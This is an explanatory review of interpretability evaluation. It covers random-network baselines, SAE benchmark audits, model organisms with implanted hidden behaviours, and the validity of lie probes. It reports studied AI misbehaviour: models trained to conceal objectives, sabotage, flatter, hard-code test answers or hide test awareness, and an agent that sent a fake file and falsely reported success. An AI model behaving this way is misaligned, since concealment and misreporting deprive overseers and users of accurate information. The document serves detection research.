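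The same paper applies this test to a trained BERT and 100 random versions of it. On 1,000 film-review sentences, probes at every layer of the trained network predicted sentiment far better than guessing, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the random networks at any layer. This does not prove that BERT has no representation of sentiment, because the gap between the trained and random networks widened in later layers, and averaging over a whole sentence may discard some of the information in the network. For part-of-speech tags, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random networks, and by a much smaller margin than their lead over always guessing the most common tag.

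### Whether a random network is really blank

Defenders of these methods can reply that a random network still receives real text and preserves much of the text's structure, so an instrument that finds structure there may be working correctly.

A probe that can identify a word can usually name its part of speech, since a word like "the" is always a determiner. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts this point but warns against concluding that BERT's other layers lack grammatical information. On this view, the important quantity is how far the trained network's result exceeds the null result.

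A test on geography measured how much training the layers adds. Researchers trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations for their names in Pythia-160m, a small open language model. In the null models, they kept the trained embeddings and randomised the rest. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and this dropped to about 38% after the random layers. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and by the end of the network the difference was about 25 times the spread among the null models, so training the layers does help. But someone who compared the final probe only with random guessing would credit the layers with a lot of geographic information that was already in the embeddings.

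Random layers can also be useful for computation. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* describes transformers in which only the embedding layers were trained and everything between them was left random. These models could still learn tasks such as modular arithmetic and recalling which items went together. A random network may therefore perform useful computations as well as retain information about its input, so it is a stricter null baseline than random guessing.

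The reply works less well for the properties that matter most here. A network with random weights has no beliefs and cannot lie. If a lie probe trained on its activations separates honest transcripts from dishonest ones, it must be using differences in the wording. A probe on the trained network can use the same differences, so the baseline for its accuracy should be the random network's accuracy rather than 50%.

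### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

SAEs need blank tests even more than probes do, because there are no labels to check their features against. Instead, researchers often use automated interpretation, which scores descriptions of the features written by a language model. A second model reads a description and predicts which new passages will activate the feature, and the score is its accuracy. If half the passages activate the feature, random guessing scores about 0.5.

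Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models of many sizes and on copies with random weights. In many settings, the SAEs for the random networks had similar automated interpretation and reconstruction scores to those for the trained networks. Some of the random networks' features may be real, because a feature that responds to one word is easy to describe and can survive random layers. An average score does not show whether an SAE's dictionary consists mostly of such word detectors or also has features for ideas that take computation to recognise. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend routine random baselines and separate measures of how abstract the features are.

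A different blank keeps the trained network and randomises part of the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built three such baselines in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. The first has a frozen decoder, so its feature directions stay random. The second has a frozen encoder, so the weights that decide which inputs activate each feature stay random, though training can still adjust a threshold. The third has a "soft-frozen" decoder, whose directions start out random and must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with where they began. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) Training adjusts everything else as usual.

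The researchers tested these baselines on the middle layer of Google's open model Gemma-2-2B, with dictionaries of 73,728 features. The best baseline scored 0.87 for automated interpretation, against 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. It scored 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, which measures how well a single feature can predict a concept such as the sentiment or language of a text. It scored 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing, which replaces some of the feature values for "Paris", for example, with those for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French.

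These comparisons take whichever baseline did best on each measure. For one common type of SAE, Korznikov and colleagues report the following averages over three training runs:

| SAE | Share of variation explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

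No single baseline matches the trained SAE on everything. Across all the models and layers in the study, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing, and it was better at reconstruction in all 30. The baselines score close enough that a high score is weak evidence of learned features, but the claim that they "match" trained SAEs is too strong.

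The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that an arbitrary feature has practically no chance of falling within the permitted distance of any starting direction, but a direction can still move part of the way towards a feature. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, the feature will be very nearly perpendicular to the starting direction. If it is exactly perpendicular, the combination 0.8 × start + 0.6 × feature satisfies the constraint and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature, whereas two random directions in that space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. A soft-frozen decoder can therefore learn quite a lot. A stricter version, which requires a similarity of at least 0.95 to the starting direction, can reach a similarity of at most about 0.31 with a perpendicular feature. It still scored 0.64 for sparse probing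 and 0.68 for causal editing, so the main criticism still holds.

The measures are partly at fault. In sparse probing, the researcher picks the most predictive of tens of thousands of features, and some of these will correlate with a concept by chance. Causal editing averages two scores, one for changing the right fact and one for leaving the others unchanged. An edit that did nothing would score 0 and 1, for an average of 0.5. At a later layer of the same model, the trained SAEs and all the baselines scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so the test could hardly distinguish any of their edits from one that did nothing.

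Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. They generated activations of 100 numbers each by adding together about 20 directions at a time from a set of 3,200. They then trained four types of SAE, each with the correct dictionary size and number of active features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four types explained about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them the most frequent ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

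More realistic data would not necessarily make the task harder, although the researchers argue that it would because real features, unlike their artificial ones, do not occur independently. The artificial features are harder to separate in another way, since random directions overlap far more in 100 dimensions than in the 2,304 of Gemma-2-2B. TopK's advantage also did not carry over to real activations, where its frozen versions again came close to the trained one. The safest conclusion is that good reconstruction does not guarantee the right features, and it remains unknown how often a real network's activations are reconstructed well from the wrong ones.

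### Which benchmarks notice the difference

SAEBench is the standard collection of tests for comparing SAEs. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of its measures, partly by running them on deliberately broken SAEs. One had entirely random weights, with a threshold that kept the usual number of features active. Another had an intact encoder but a shuffled decoder, so that each feature had some other feature's direction.

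| Measure | Trained | Random weights | Shuffled decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.744 | 0.857 |
| Sparse probing, larger set of tasks | 0.881 | 0.745 | 0.881 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.790 | 0.694 | 0.790 |
| Causal editing | 0.697 | 0.291 | 0.290 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.046 | 0.002 | 0.004 |

The random SAE scored lower than the trained SAE on all six metrics. This is consistent with Korznikov and colleagues' finding that baselines scored close to trained SAEs, since their baselines were half random and half trained. The random SAE still scored 0.745 on sparse probing, which could easily pass for a weak but genuine result without a random SAE for comparison. Targeted probe perturbation barely distinguishes the two SAEs, because the drop from 0.046 (trained) to 0.002 (random) is only about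 1.5 times the standard deviation of the trained SAE's score.

Shuffling the decoder had no visible effect on either version of sparse probing or on automated interpretation, because they use only the encoder. Someone who relied on these measures and then steered a model with the decoder's directions would be using untested directions.

Spurious correlation removal shows that a measure can pass a blank test and still be bad. The researcher trains a probe on biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are men, then deletes the SAE features most associated with gender and checks how much of the bias disappears. The measure clearly separates trained from random SAEs. On artificial data, however, Chanin found that it scored a perfect SAE, with every direction and activation correct, below 11 of 35 imperfect ones. When he deleted 500 features instead of the usual 10, its rank correlation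 with the true quality of the SAEs' directions was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to get worse scores. Chanin recommends dropping both this measure and targeted probe perturbation. He found the larger version of sparse probing the most reliable of the six measures, though even that separated similar SAEs poorly.

Measures that rely on human labels have done better in image models. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used bird photographs labeled with attributes such as belly pattern, and everyday scenes labeled with objects. For each label, they found up to three SAE features that together best predicted it, and scored the agreement. They then used an image generator to change one thing in a picture, such as turning a solid belly into a striped one, and checked whether the matched features switched on or off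 accordingly.

Both scores fell clearly when the researchers replaced the trained SAEs with an untrained one or with random activations, and the score based on edited images fell almost to zero. Three existing measures did worse. A score for whether each feature responds to similar images hardly changed. Another, based on how well features predict labels, distinguished the trained SAEs from the replacements on the everyday scenes but not on the birds. The third, which measures whether images that were close together in the original model stay close together in the SAE, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones. Random projections tend to preserve distances, so an SAE's high score on this measure is weak evidence that its features are meaningful.

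Klotz and colleagues also subtract an untrained SAE's matching score before comparing dictionaries of different sizes, because larger dictionaries contain more chance matches and so score higher even without training. Their approach needs labels, however, and these do not exist for a language model's beliefs.

### How a random network differs from a chemist's blank

When a chemist tests a sample for lead, the blank goes through the same steps as the sample and ideally differs from it only in containing no lead. A random network differs from a trained one in almost every respect. It lacks grammar, knowledge of the world and a sense of tone, as well as any representation of lying. If a lie probe does better on the trained network, training has added something that helps the probe sort the transcripts. That could be a representation of lying, of false statements, or of a nervous writing style.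 The p-value would be equally small in each case, so more runs on random networks will not identify which of these competing explanations is right.

Blanks also can't show what an instrument misses, because a probe that never reports the property would be right about every blank. To find an instrument's detection limit, researchers need networks that have the property, in known amounts if possible.

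A partly trained copy of the network is a closer match than a random one because it has some grammar and knowledge, but it still differs in much more than honesty. The closest equivalent of the chemist's blank is a pair of models with the same starting point and nearly the same training, where only one has learned to lie about a particular subject. Researchers have to train such pairs because they do not occur naturally.

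## Tests on models built to have a known property

Interpretability researchers build reference models, which they usually call model organisms, to have a known property. A person or program that has not been told the property then looks for it, and the hit rate is the share of attempts that find it. Laboratories use a similar test to measure how often an instrument misses lead. They prepare samples with known amounts, give them to an analyst who does not know the amounts, and count the correct answers.

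How much a model's makers know about it depends on how they built it. If they compiled the network from a program, they know every step of its computation. If they trained it to follow a written rule, they know what answer it should give for each input, but not how it arrives at that answer. If they trained it to flatter its users, they know little beyond the fact that it does.

### Networks compiled from a program

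*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns short, readable programs into transformer weights. One of the programs computes, at each position in a string, what fraction of the letters so far are "x". For the string "xacx" the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiled network keeps 14 numbers per token in its residual stream. Twelve encode the input, one records whether the current letter is an "x", and one holds the fraction. The network first computes whether each letter is an "x", which gives 1, 0, 0, 1 for this string, and an attention step then averages these values over the positions so far. Because it is known which number records an "x", researchers can check whether an instrument meant to find it picks the right one.

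Compiled networks differ greatly from trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and every variable has its own part of the residual stream, so there is no superposition for a sparse autoencoder to untangle. For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained 86 small transformers to carry out known algorithms with more natural-looking weights. They assigned each step of the algorithm to a component of the network. During training, they replaced the value of a step in the algorithm, and the activation of its component in the network, with those from a second input, and penalised any difference between the two outputs. With this penalty alone, other components could still influence the answer, so they also replaced the activations of components that should play no part and penalised any change in the output.

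Gupta and colleagues used 16 of these models to compare methods for finding circuits, the sets of connected components that carry out a task. Two of the methods were ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, and subnetwork probing, which learns which components it can switch off by using gradients, measures of how much the output would change if a number inside the network changed slightly. Earlier researchers had found the two about equally good on circuits that people had worked out by hand, but ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing on the new models (p ≈ 0.0004).

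Part of that difference may come from the reference models. Gupta and colleagues found that the models had unusually small gradients, possibly because they had been trained to perfect scores. Small gradients would handicap a method that relies on them, though another gradient method did about as well as ACDC, so not every such method was affected. The known answer also depends slightly on how it is checked. Components outside the circuit had no effect when the researchers replaced their activations with average values, but some had an effect when the researchers set their activations to zero. Zeroing is widely considered unreliable, but Gupta and colleagues accept that the circuits may not be entirely correct. Each network also performs only one small task and has too few features for a useful test of sparse autoencoders.

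### Searching for a hidden behaviour

To study larger models, researchers usually fine-tune an existing one, which means training it further on new examples. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in the automatic grader that rewards models during training, and to conceal this objective. They then ran an auditing game in which teams who did not know the objective tried to discover it with a range of tools, including sparse autoencoders. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. Four teams and one model are too few to tell which tools led to success, and no team can repeat the game once it knows the objective.

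Language models can repeat an audit as many times as researchers want. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes several automated auditors. One found 7 of 10 implanted behaviours by holding hundreds of conversations with each model. Another had to find the root cause of a model's misbehaviour. TAO Daily's *Anthropic unveils ‘auditing agents’ to test for AI misalignment* reports that it succeeded 10–13% of the time in a single investigation and 42% of the time when researchers combined the findings of several.

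AuditBench is a larger and more systematic version of the game. Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. They implanted each behaviour using either conversations that demonstrate it or 40,000 invented documents that describe a model with it. Many of the resulting models revealed their behaviour when asked, so the researchers used two methods to train them not to. One method trains the model only on good answers that don't reveal the behaviour, and the other, KTO, also penalises answers that do. Each behaviour was implanted with all four combinations of training, which makes 56 models.

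The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which questioned the target model at length and then submitted ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. This tool is black-box, meaning it uses only the target's inputs and outputs. A helper model writes many varied openings, and the target continues them as plain text, outside the chat format. Two similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%.

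White-box tools, which use weights or activations, did less well. The five white-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession. They made almost no difference on the equivalent models trained on conversations, and they lowered success by about 4 percentage points on models trained with KTO. Steering with a direction meant to make models more honest had the lowest success rate, 22.3% overall. The steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator pursued these false leads.

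These scores measure a tool and its user together. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools often failed to help the investigator even when they revealed useful evidence on their own. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the answers to test cases. A sparse autoencoder showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about coding and missed the behaviour. Tools did help in other cases. For one model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with an activation oracle and 15 with each of two black-box tools.

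### Known rules and a fixed number of questions

An auditor may find a hidden behaviour because the model disclosed it. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports audits of 163 models with implanted biases. Auditors with only chat access did better the more often a model's written reasoning stated its bias, with a correlation of 0.79 across all the models. A white-box tool tested on such models may seem useful when asking the model another question would have worked as well.

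In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) control for this by deciding in advance what each model will say about itself. They fine-tuned 720 copies of a small model, Gemma-2-2B, to answer yes or no according to a decision tree. Each input has ten fields, such as a car's colour and horsepower, and the tree uses between one and four of them. A third of the models learned to explain their true rule, a third to give a confident explanation based on the wrong fields, and a third learned no explanation.

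An agent sees a model's answers to ten random inputs, along with the output of at most one tool, and writes down the rule it thinks the model follows. Another language model applies that rule to the other 90 inputs, and the score is the percentage of the model's answers it predicts correctly:

| Extra information | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
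| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Voting program (no language model) | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

Asking the model to explain itself worked best of all the tools when its explanations were truthful, but was worse than using no tool when they were not. Relevance patching, a refined gradient method that scores how much each field contributed to the answer, helped in every condition, by 3.7 to 6.4 percentage points. The sparse autoencoder, the logit lens (which converts internal activations directly into word scores) and circuit tracing (which maps how features feed into others) gave no reliable gain. Circuit tracing was as much as 2.3 points worse than no tool.

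Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any tool can add. For the best possible predictor,

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

Here I is the information, measured in nats, that the tool's output adds about the model's answer beyond what the questions, the ten answers and any explanation already provide. If I is zero, the tool cannot help. A gain of 5 percentage points requires at least 0.005 nats, since √(0.005 / 2) = 0.05.

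The agents are not ideal predictors, however, so a tool could also help them by drawing attention to information they already had. The voting program's score shows how much they missed. Without access to the network's internals, the program searches for decision trees that fit the ten answers and takes a vote among them, and it comes within 0.2 points of relevance patching when explanations are false. The program does have an advantage, because it is designed around the fact that the rule is a tree.

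The fields the agents named are better evidence that relevance patching reads something internal. The researchers scored these with F1, which is 100% only if the agent names every field in the rule and no others. In models without explanations, agents scored 61.6% with no tool and 78.4% with relevance patching, and the voting program scored 68.0%. The advantage of relevance patching is much smaller in the accuracy figures because an agent can know that horsepower matters without knowing where the cut-off lies.

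Zhong and colleagues then examined what the tools' scores depended on in one of the scenarios. Whether the rule used a field accounted for 56% of the variation in relevance patching scores, but only 2% in logit lens scores. Another 47% of the variation in logit lens scores came from which field it was, regardless of the rule. The logit lens scores mostly reflected what was in the input rather than what the model did with it.

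### A reference model for unspoken test awareness

A model may suspect a test on one prompt and not on the next, so a reference model for this property needs a separate label for each answer. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained Qwen3.5-27B to produce such labels. They fine-tuned it on 164,470 invented documents about a family of models that write § in an answer whenever they believe someone is testing them. They then trained it to stop mentioning tests or the sign in its reasoning.

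How often the sign appears depends strongly on what the model is told. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, the sign appeared in 5.0% of answers when the model was told only that it belonged to this family, in 94.3% when it was also told that this was an evaluation, and in none when it was told that this was not an evaluation. The sign is not a perfect label, because even when told of an evaluation, the model left it out of 38% of its answers to WildChat, a set of real user conversations.

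Without such a hint, the sign mostly follows the format of the question. It appeared in almost every answer to the multiple-choice exam MMLU. Across prompts, it was more common where the original model's reasoning included a remark that something looked like a test question (rank correlation 0.42), but not where it included a suspicion that someone was probing the model's behaviour (−0.09). An instrument that predicted the sign perfectly might therefore be detecting exam questions and still miss a model's suspicion that a request is a trap.

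Donnelly and colleagues built their instruments on the original model, which had never learned what the sign meant, and applied them to activations from before the sign appeared. Besides probes and activation oracles, they tested the Jacobian lens, which translates an activation into words using the average effect of that layer on the model's later output. They scored each instrument by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen answer with the sign gets a higher reading than one without it. A value of 0.5 is chance. The best version of each instrument gave:

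| Instrument | WildChat | BBH | EvalAwareBench | Triggers | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.794 | 0.850 | 0.512 | 0.527 | 0.661 |
| Jacobian lens | 0.821 | 0.777 | 0.657 | 0.516 | 0.717 |
| Activation oracle | 0.562 | 0.716 | 0.702 | 0.517 | 0.632 |

EvalAwareBench and Triggers are the two sets designed to study test awareness, and no instrument did better than chance on Triggers. The high scores on BBH, a set of reasoning problems, are hard to interpret because the first word of each prompt is either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the sign with an AUC of 0.973. Each row is also the best of many attempts, since the researchers tried ten probes, 22 versions of the Jacobian lens and 18 of the oracle, at several positions in the text. When they switched off the oracle's special training and again took the best of 18, the median was 0.580, so the special training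 contributed about 0.05.

A direction that can steer a model does not necessarily work as a detector. Donnelly and colleagues tested a direction derived from the difference between prompts that announce a test and prompts that announce real use. Adding it to the activations raised the share of HarmBench answers containing the sign from 5.0% to 40.8%. But when used as a probe at the same position as in the table, the direction had a median AUC of 0.485, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

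### Do planted properties resemble natural ones?

All these tests assume that an implanted property resembles, inside the network, one that arose in ordinary training, just as a physicist's injected signal has to resemble a real one. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) gives good reason to doubt that assumption.

They ran 33 fine-tuned models and their originals on 10,000 pieces of random web text and, for each of the first five tokens, averaged the difference

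δ = h_fine-tuned − h_original

δ was related to the fine-tuning even though the text was not. When the researchers added a multiple of δ to the activations of a model trained on false facts about cake baking, and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model produced something like a scientific baking manual. An agent given such results identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. The best agent with only chat access did so for 39%, even though it could ask ten times as many questions.

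Minder and colleagues think this is overfitting. If every training example is about cake, a model can lower its error by favoring cake regardless of the input. When they removed this constant bias, all three models they tested got worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two of the three got better at predicting ordinary text. Broad fine-tuning, the kind that turns a raw model into a chat assistant, left few or no traces. A tool that scores well on narrowly trained models may therefore be detecting only a constant bias that a natural property would not produce.

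Mixing unrelated text into the training data seemed to work as a remedy in one study but had inconsistent results in a broader one. When Minder and colleagues used equal parts of unrelated text and the original training data, their agents could no longer reliably identify even the topic, though some models also learned the false facts less well. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) implanted three harmless quirks, including a preference for Italian food, in small models using seven training methods. They adjusted the training until the models with a given quirk showed it about equally often. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, mixing in unrelated data made the quirk harder to find in two, made it easier in two and made little difference in four.

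The training method mattered much more. Activation oracles led an investigator to the quirk 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models, but only 16.3% of the time in "student" models that had learned it by imitating a directly trained model's answers. The rate fell to 10.8% when the researchers added the quirk to the original model's own preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Of their methods, this is probably the closest to how a quirk would arise by accident. Using different training data for the same quirk also changed the results, but reshuffling the data hardly did, so chance variation in training is unlikely to explain these differences. All the models had only about a billion weights, and Szablewski and colleagues do not know whether larger models with more serious behaviours would show the same pattern.

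One way around the problem is to use properties that researchers did not implant. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied Chinese models that their developers had trained to avoid politically sensitive subjects. These models often make false statements about the Tiananmen Square protests but occasionally answer correctly, which suggests that they know the facts. Natural test cases like these are rare, and researchers must infer what the model knows instead of deciding it themselves.

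In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) established the causes of ordinary oddities in model behaviour by experiment. Google's Gemma-3-27B, for example, misread a line of code in 26 of 30 attempts. Its answer was that a function called with the numbers 10 and 2 returns values from 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11. The researchers showed that the misleading names of the function's two inputs caused the mistake, since changing them from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced it to 1 of 30 attempts.

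In a prediction task built from thousands of such experiments, a language model read a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, then estimated whether the change would alter the behaviour. It could also consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. For both models studied, none of these tools improved its predictions over reading the conversation alone. Other predictors and different settings gave the same result.

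The tools usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the changes that altered behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted quirks are easier to find because they seem out of place. If a tool finds cats in a model's activations during a conversation about tax, the auditor has an obvious lead. With natural behaviour, the cause is usually already in the prompt, so a tool that reports the prompt's contents adds nothing.

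This result does not isolate the effect of planting, because the task changed too. In the auditing games, an investigator looks for a standing trait of the model, but here the predictor must work out which detail of a prompt produced one response. A hidden objective that arose naturally might still show up as foreign content. Pando's rules were planted, but they also concern which parts of the input matter, and sparse autoencoders gave no reliable help there either. The kind of question may therefore matter as much as whether the property was planted. The predictors also could not use interventions, which would have come close to running the experiment, and no one knows how high they could score without them.

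### What a hit rate says about an unknown model

A hit rate describes how often a particular investigator, using a particular tool, found certain properties implanted in certain ways. To apply it to an unknown model, an evaluator must judge which reference models that model resembles, and the result depends heavily on that judgement.

Suppose that before an audit there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and that the auditor never raises a false alarm. On AuditBench's easiest models, the ones trained on documents with the milder training against confession, the best tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs. If the unknown model is like these and the audit finds nothing, the chance of a hidden behaviour falls to

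0.10 × 0.134 / (0.10 × 0.134 + 0.90) = 0.015

Average success was 22.2% on the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and then with KTO. If the unknown model is like those, the same clean result lowers the chance only to 8%. An auditor can't tell from the audit which of the two figures applies.

The reliability of a positive finding depends just as much on the false-alarm rate. If an auditor with a 58% hit rate also flags one in ten models that have no hidden behaviour, a flagged model has a 39% chance of having one, given the same prior probability. AuditBench cannot be used to measure the false-alarm rate, because every model in it has an implanted behaviour and the investigator always submits ten guesses, at least some of which are usually wrong.

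Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, included harmless models as blanks. A person working with an automated agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. The design is right, but five models are too few to estimate the error rates precisely. An auditor who catches only 37% of saboteurs would still catch three out of three 5% of the time, and one who wrongly flags 78% of harmless models would still clear two out of two 5% of the time. The saboteurs also hadn't been trained to hide what they were doing.

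A tool's failure on a reference model can be more informative than its success. If a tool cannot find a simple rule in a small model, it is unlikely to find a subtle one in a large model. Gupta et al. and Zhong et al. both defend their artificial tests on these grounds. The argument holds only if the reference models are easier in every way that matters to the tool. InterpBench's models have tiny gradients, which can make them harder for some methods to analyze.

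Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on models made by many methods, with the behaviour equally strong in all of them. This gives a range of hit rates instead of one. For a model whose history is unknown, the lowest rate is a safer guide than the average. Even the lowest rate may be too high, because Szablewski and colleagues expect properties acquired earlier in training to be even harder to find.

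## Tests of whether lie detectors measure lying

Researchers usually get a language model to lie by instructing it to, often while also giving it a role to play or a suspicious topic. A probe fitted to these examples may detect the instruction, the role or the topic instead of the lie, which psychologists would call a problem of construct validity. Researchers test for this problem with examples that include only the lie or only these other features.

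### What counts as a lie

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) counts a statement as a lie if it is false and the model believes it is false. If someone fine-tunes a model to say that the sky is green, the model lies only if it still represents the sky as some other colour. It might instead have come to believe the claim, or have learned the words as a reflex. *Telling FIBS* drops the requirement that the statement be false. Under its definition, a model that believes Sydney is Australia's capital and says "Canberra" to mislead has told a knowing falsehood, even though the answer is right. In both definitions, the model says p while representing not-p.

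A label of this kind needs evidence about what the model represents, and *Telling FIBS* accepts three types. The conversation may contain the fact, as when a tool reports a failed payment and the model tells the user that the payment went through. The model may reliably give one answer without pressure and the opposite answer under pressure. Or it may have done well on training data that it could hardly have learned without also learning the fact. All three types are indirect, and even the first assumes that the model registered what it read.

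Other labels are easier to obtain, but they pick out different cases:

| Case | False statement? | Instruction to deceive? | Deceptive topic? | Lie? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model misremembers a date | Yes | No | No | No |
| A model that has orders to deceive answers correctly anyway | No | Yes | No | No |
| A model explains accurately how a famous fraud worked | No | No | Yes | No |
| A model playing a flat-earther says the Earth is flat | Yes | No | No | Depends on whose belief counts |
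| A model says a failed payment went through | Yes | No | No | Yes |

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) judges role-play against the default assistant's belief, meaning the answer it gives consistently when it has no incentive to lie. By that standard, a model playing a flat-earther is lying when it says the earth is flat. The researchers chose this standard for safety reasons, since users see the same falsehood whatever the model's reason for producing it. Someone who wanted to detect an intention to mislead would choose a different standard.

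A test can also label deception without assessing what the model believes. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares what an AI agent tells its user with the record of what its tools did. One agent had to forward a return label but could not read the attachment. It wrote its own text file under the original filename, sent that, and reported that it had sent the printable label. The paper classifies such reports as falsification, concealment or equivocation, and only falsification requires a false statement. Its probes read the activations of a different model as that model processes the transcript. Such a probe might detect that a report conflicts with the record, but it cannot measure what the agent represented when it wrote the report.

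### Apollo's probe and its threshold

The best-known lie probe comes from Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, who published it in 2025. In their main training set, the model reads each statement of fact twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest, so the set contains no lies that the model chose to tell. The probe is a logistic regression on activations from the statement, excluding its end. Because the statement's words are the same both times, the probe can separate the two versions only by how the instruction changes these activations.

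The researchers score a new answer by averaging the probe's output over the answer's tokens. They set the threshold so that the probe should flag 1% of the answers in Alpaca, a collection of ordinary requests and answers. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) cites AUCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for the probe on strategic deception, where 0.5 is chance. At the 1% threshold, the probe reportedly caught 96% of the lies in a role-playing test.

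Cooney and colleagues could reproduce the 96% only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. The probe judges an answer by its average token score, but the code pooled the tokens of all the ordinary answers and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of their individual scores. With the threshold set on answer averages, the probe caught 73.2%. Pooling would make the threshold too low if a few short ordinary answers had high scores, because they would contribute few tokens. Suppose 98 ordinary answers have 200 tokens each and low scores, while two have five tokens each and high scores. The high-scoring tokens are only 10 of 19,610, so a threshold above 99% of tokens can still be below the averages of both short answers. The probe then flags 2% of the ordinary answers instead of 1%, and it catches more lies than it would with a correct threshold.

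The label raises a more basic problem. If the two instructions are equally common, Jayabahu notes, the label "the instruction was deceptive" agrees with the label "the model lied" in this share of cases:

agreement = ½ [(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

Here d is the rate at which the model lies under each instruction. If the model lies 5% of the time under the honest instruction and 80% of the time under the deceptive one, the share of correct labels is ½ (0.95 + 0.80) = 0.875, so one label in eight is wrong. Jayabahu also inserted answers that stated nothing true or false about the question. Probes could still distinguish which instruction the model had received, so a high score on that task does not by itself show that a probe detects lying.

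The wording of the instructions used to fit a probe also affects its AUC. Vikram Natarajan and colleagues fitted about 2,000 probes using different pairs of instructions and tested them all on the same data. According to Jayabahu, they attribute 70.6% of the variation in AUC to the choice of instruction pair.

### Aliasing, worked through

An instruction to deceive and a lie at least come apart occasionally. In some training sets two labels agree in every example. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing and studies it in a small game. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite, so these are the prescribed answers:

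| | The bit is 0 | The bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| An ally asks | 0 | 1 |
| A rival asks | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher fits a truth probe only on the ally row, because honest examples are the easiest to collect. The bit and the answer are always equal in that row, so a probe that reads the bit and a probe that reads the coming answer would both be perfect, however many ally trials they were tested on. In the rival row, the probe that reads the bit still ranks every trial correctly, while the probe that reads the answer ranks every trial backwards. A control task would not expose the problem either, because neither probe relies on memorising.

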